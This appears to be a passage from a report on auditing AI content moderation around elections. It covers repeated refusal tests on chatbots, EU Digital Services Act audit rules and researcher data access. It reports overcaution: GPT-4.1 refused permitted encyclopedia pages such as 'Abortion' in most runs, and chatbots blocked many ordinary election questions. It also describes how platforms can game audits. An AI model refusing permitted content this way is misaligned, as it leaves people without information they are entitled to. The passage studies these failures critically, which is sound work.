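The researchers then ran individual pages another 100 times using GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular checks, so a single run had missed a page that the model usually refuses.

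If a moderation model removed the same permitted text 75% of the time, and 1,000 people posted it, about 750 would have their posts removed, and no one could explain to them why the other 250 kept theirs. An auditor should run each test post perhaps ten times and report how many posts get different verdicts.

Repeated tests during a campaign have to detect changes in both the model and what voters write about. To check the model, the auditor can submit a fixed set of labelled posts every night and compare the verdicts with the previous night's, using the same paired test as for names. The auditor still needs the weekly fresh sample because the fixed set doesn't include new topics, such as a rumour that started yesterday.

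Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an auditor compares 12 independent groups every night, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one on a night when nothing has changed is about 46%. The auditor can rule out most false alarms by repeating the test before calling the engineers.

AI Watchman measures whether chatbots will repeat encyclopedia content and whether one moderation service flags it. It does not measure how platforms decide what to do with users' posts. The best-known audit from the 2024 elections, *Chatbots* by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, has the same limit. It tested how reliably Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT blocked election questions. Microsoft and Google had added such blocks after earlier tests found factual errors and advice on spreading disinformation in chatbots' answers.

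Gemini blocked 98% of the prompts and Copilot about half, while ChatGPT's website had no extra election filter. On questions about the European Parliament election, Copilot blocked 90% in English, 72% in French and 28% in German. These percentages measure how often a filter acted, whether or not it should have, so they aren't error rates.

Two research methods transfer well to platforms. One is to change a single element of a prompt at a time, such as "EU election" to "US election". *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) adds that automated runs should keep the internet address and browser settings the same, so that nothing else varies.

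An audit should also test the product that people use. Gemini's election filter worked on its website but was missing from the version offered to software developers. Similarly, a researcher who gives Facebook's published rules to the developer version of a model has tested only that model with those rules, not Facebook's moderation system, which may use a different prompt and threshold and run several filters before the model.

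### Who can see enough to do this

A platform's staff can carry out the whole protocol. Everyone else lacks some part of the evidence.

| Who | Removed posts | Posts left up | Prompt, scores and model | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any time |
| Auditors under EU law | Yes | Yes | Yes, including test systems | At least once a year |
| Vetted researchers in the EU | If an approved request covers them | Yes, within the request | If an approved request covers them | After an application |
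| Other researchers | Very few | Public posts, often incomplete | No | Any time |
| Campaigns | Their own, and those supporters report | Public posts | No | Any time |

The auditors' powers come from the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess risks to elections every year, and also before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Using a language model to moderate election posts seems to qualify, though the platform makes that judgement first. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of whether they have complied.

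The detailed rules for these audits are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which gives auditors access to data, staff and test environments. Auditors choose their samples without interference from the platform, make them representative and justify their size. The regulation's introduction suggests that they reproduce the platform's accuracy figures and run adversarial tests. A firm that has tested the platform's moderation as a consultant should not then audit it.

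A yearly audit may end months after the vote. The platform also chooses and hires the auditor, who bases the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If the benchmark is average precision across everything the platform removes, an auditor could find the platform compliant without calculating a false-removal rate for election posts. The regulation states that more frequent audits may be necessary, and it requires auditors to record breaches that lasted only a limited period. A regulator could build on both provisions.

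The Commission's election guidelines come closer to what voters need. They recommend that platforms assess whether their election measures work and show, during electoral periods, that moderation doesn't affect the equality of candidates. They also call for well-documented incident procedures, so that platforms can review their own responses afterwards, and for a review after each election with a public version. The statistics listed for that review include response times, the reach of posts the platform acted on and the number of violations. They don't include false removals or missed violations, so a platform could supply every figure on the list without revealing how often its model was wrong.

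Researchers have a separate right to data under Article 40. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, they must, among other conditions, belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator approves each project, so a team has to apply long before the campaign. Article 40 also covers public data, but the right has worked poorly in practice. Science Feedback asked six platforms for random samples of posts in December 2024 and again in October 2025. Only LinkedIn supplied one, while TikTok and YouTube gave access that took extra work to use.

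The EU also runs a public database where platforms report their moderation restrictions and the reasons for them. It can show that a platform's removals for a particular reason doubled in the week before a vote. It omits the posts themselves to protect personal data, so nobody can use it to check whether a removal was right. It also omits missed violations, because it records only restrictions. Entries state whether the platform used automation, but they don't distinguish a language model from a keyword filter.

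Americans have less information for an audit than Europeans do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), published 12 days before the midterms, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their AI systems work, how they test those systems or how far AI has replaced human oversight. Researchers got little or no access, and any they got was voluntary. The institute blames the lack of a US law requiring disclosure or risk assessments, which leaves platforms little incentive to be transparent. The EU's experience suggests that such a law would help only if somebody enforced it.

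The Oversight Board is partly an insider at Meta and partly an outsider. It had early access for the research it began in October, so it may know more about the errors of Meta's language models than any independent researcher. The more numbers Meta lets the Board publish, the more useful that knowledge will be to voters.

Campaigns and civil society groups mostly collect cases. During EU elections, monitors can flag posts through a Rapid Response System, but EDMO Ireland notes that the platforms are "not obliged to do anything with the flagged content". The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) analysed 172 problematic posts and incidents from one campaign. Monitors can use such a collection to prove that failures occurred and show what they looked like, but not to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many posts they would have had to read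 to find every case.

Outsiders can also submit test material. Techlife News' *TikTok Bad at Culling US Election Misinformation Ads* reports that in 2022 the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted false election advertisements to Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and that TikTok did badly at screening them out. Meta objected that twenty advertisements were too small a sample, according to CNN Prima News.

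Meta had a point that small samples give imprecise estimates. If a platform accepts 10 of 20 false advertisements, its true acceptance rate could be from about 27% to 73%. But 20 advertisements are enough to show that a filter fails often. The method suits advertisements because the tester can withdraw them before they run. An ordinary post goes live at once, and testers should not expose real voters to false voting instructions.

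Rival campaigns could each give the removal notices sent to their accounts to a neutral university team, whose reviewers could compare the two sides' false removals. This would be better evidence than separate lists of complaints from each campaign, even though the sample would consist of professional campaign posts, which probably differ from ordinary voters' posts, and a campaign might withhold embarrassing removals.

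### Gaming, privacy and secrecy

Platforms object that publishing an audit helps the people the classifier is meant to stop, because a forger who learns that the model misses most fakes in one language will use that language. This is a fair reason to fix a fault before describing it, as security researchers do with software flaws, but a weak reason to publish nothing. False-removal rates give forgers very little help, and a platform can hold back its exact threshold and the test posts until the polls close.

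Platforms can game an audit. If engineers know which posts are in the test set, they can adjust the prompt until the model passes without making it more accurate on other posts. The auditor should keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly. A platform might also show auditors a more careful model than the one it uses. The EU regulation counts errors in the test environment among the misstatements that auditors must look for. An auditor can check by submitting a few thousand recent live posts to the test model and comparing its verdicts with the ones the platform gave.

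Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because removed posts may contain addresses, medical details or accusations against private people, and a list of users sorted by party would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it. Auditors can reduce the risk by labelling what a post supports rather than what its author believes, and by removing names that don't affect the verdict. Reviewers should work on the platform's secured machines, and the published tables should leave out very small groups. The audit can also exclude private messages. Some risk remains, but it is modest compared with the risk already created by what the platform's own reviewers see.

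Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and Brazil's electoral court accepted that reason when it sealed Meta's technical documents. An auditor may need to see the prompt and the scores, but the public needs only the rule, the sample sizes, both error rates for each side, and the uncertainty in those rates. A competitor could not rebuild a model from what the public needs.

Publishing results during a campaign also has political consequences. If a table shows that a platform wrongly removed twice as many attacks on the governor as on Reyes, Reyes's campaign will use it in an advertisement the same day. The auditor can limit the damage by announcing the publication dates and method before seeing any data, so that neither side can claim the auditor timed the release to hurt it. Withholding the table until after the vote would also favour one side, most likely the governor's.

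When a platform publishes an audit, it also has to correct the errors the audit found. Suppose the audit traces the gap to the model treating "lied" as an accusation of crime. The platform rewrites that part of the prompt and runs the labelled posts again to check that the model doesn't miss more violations than before. It then searches its records for every post removed for the same reason and restores them all, including those whose authors never appealed.
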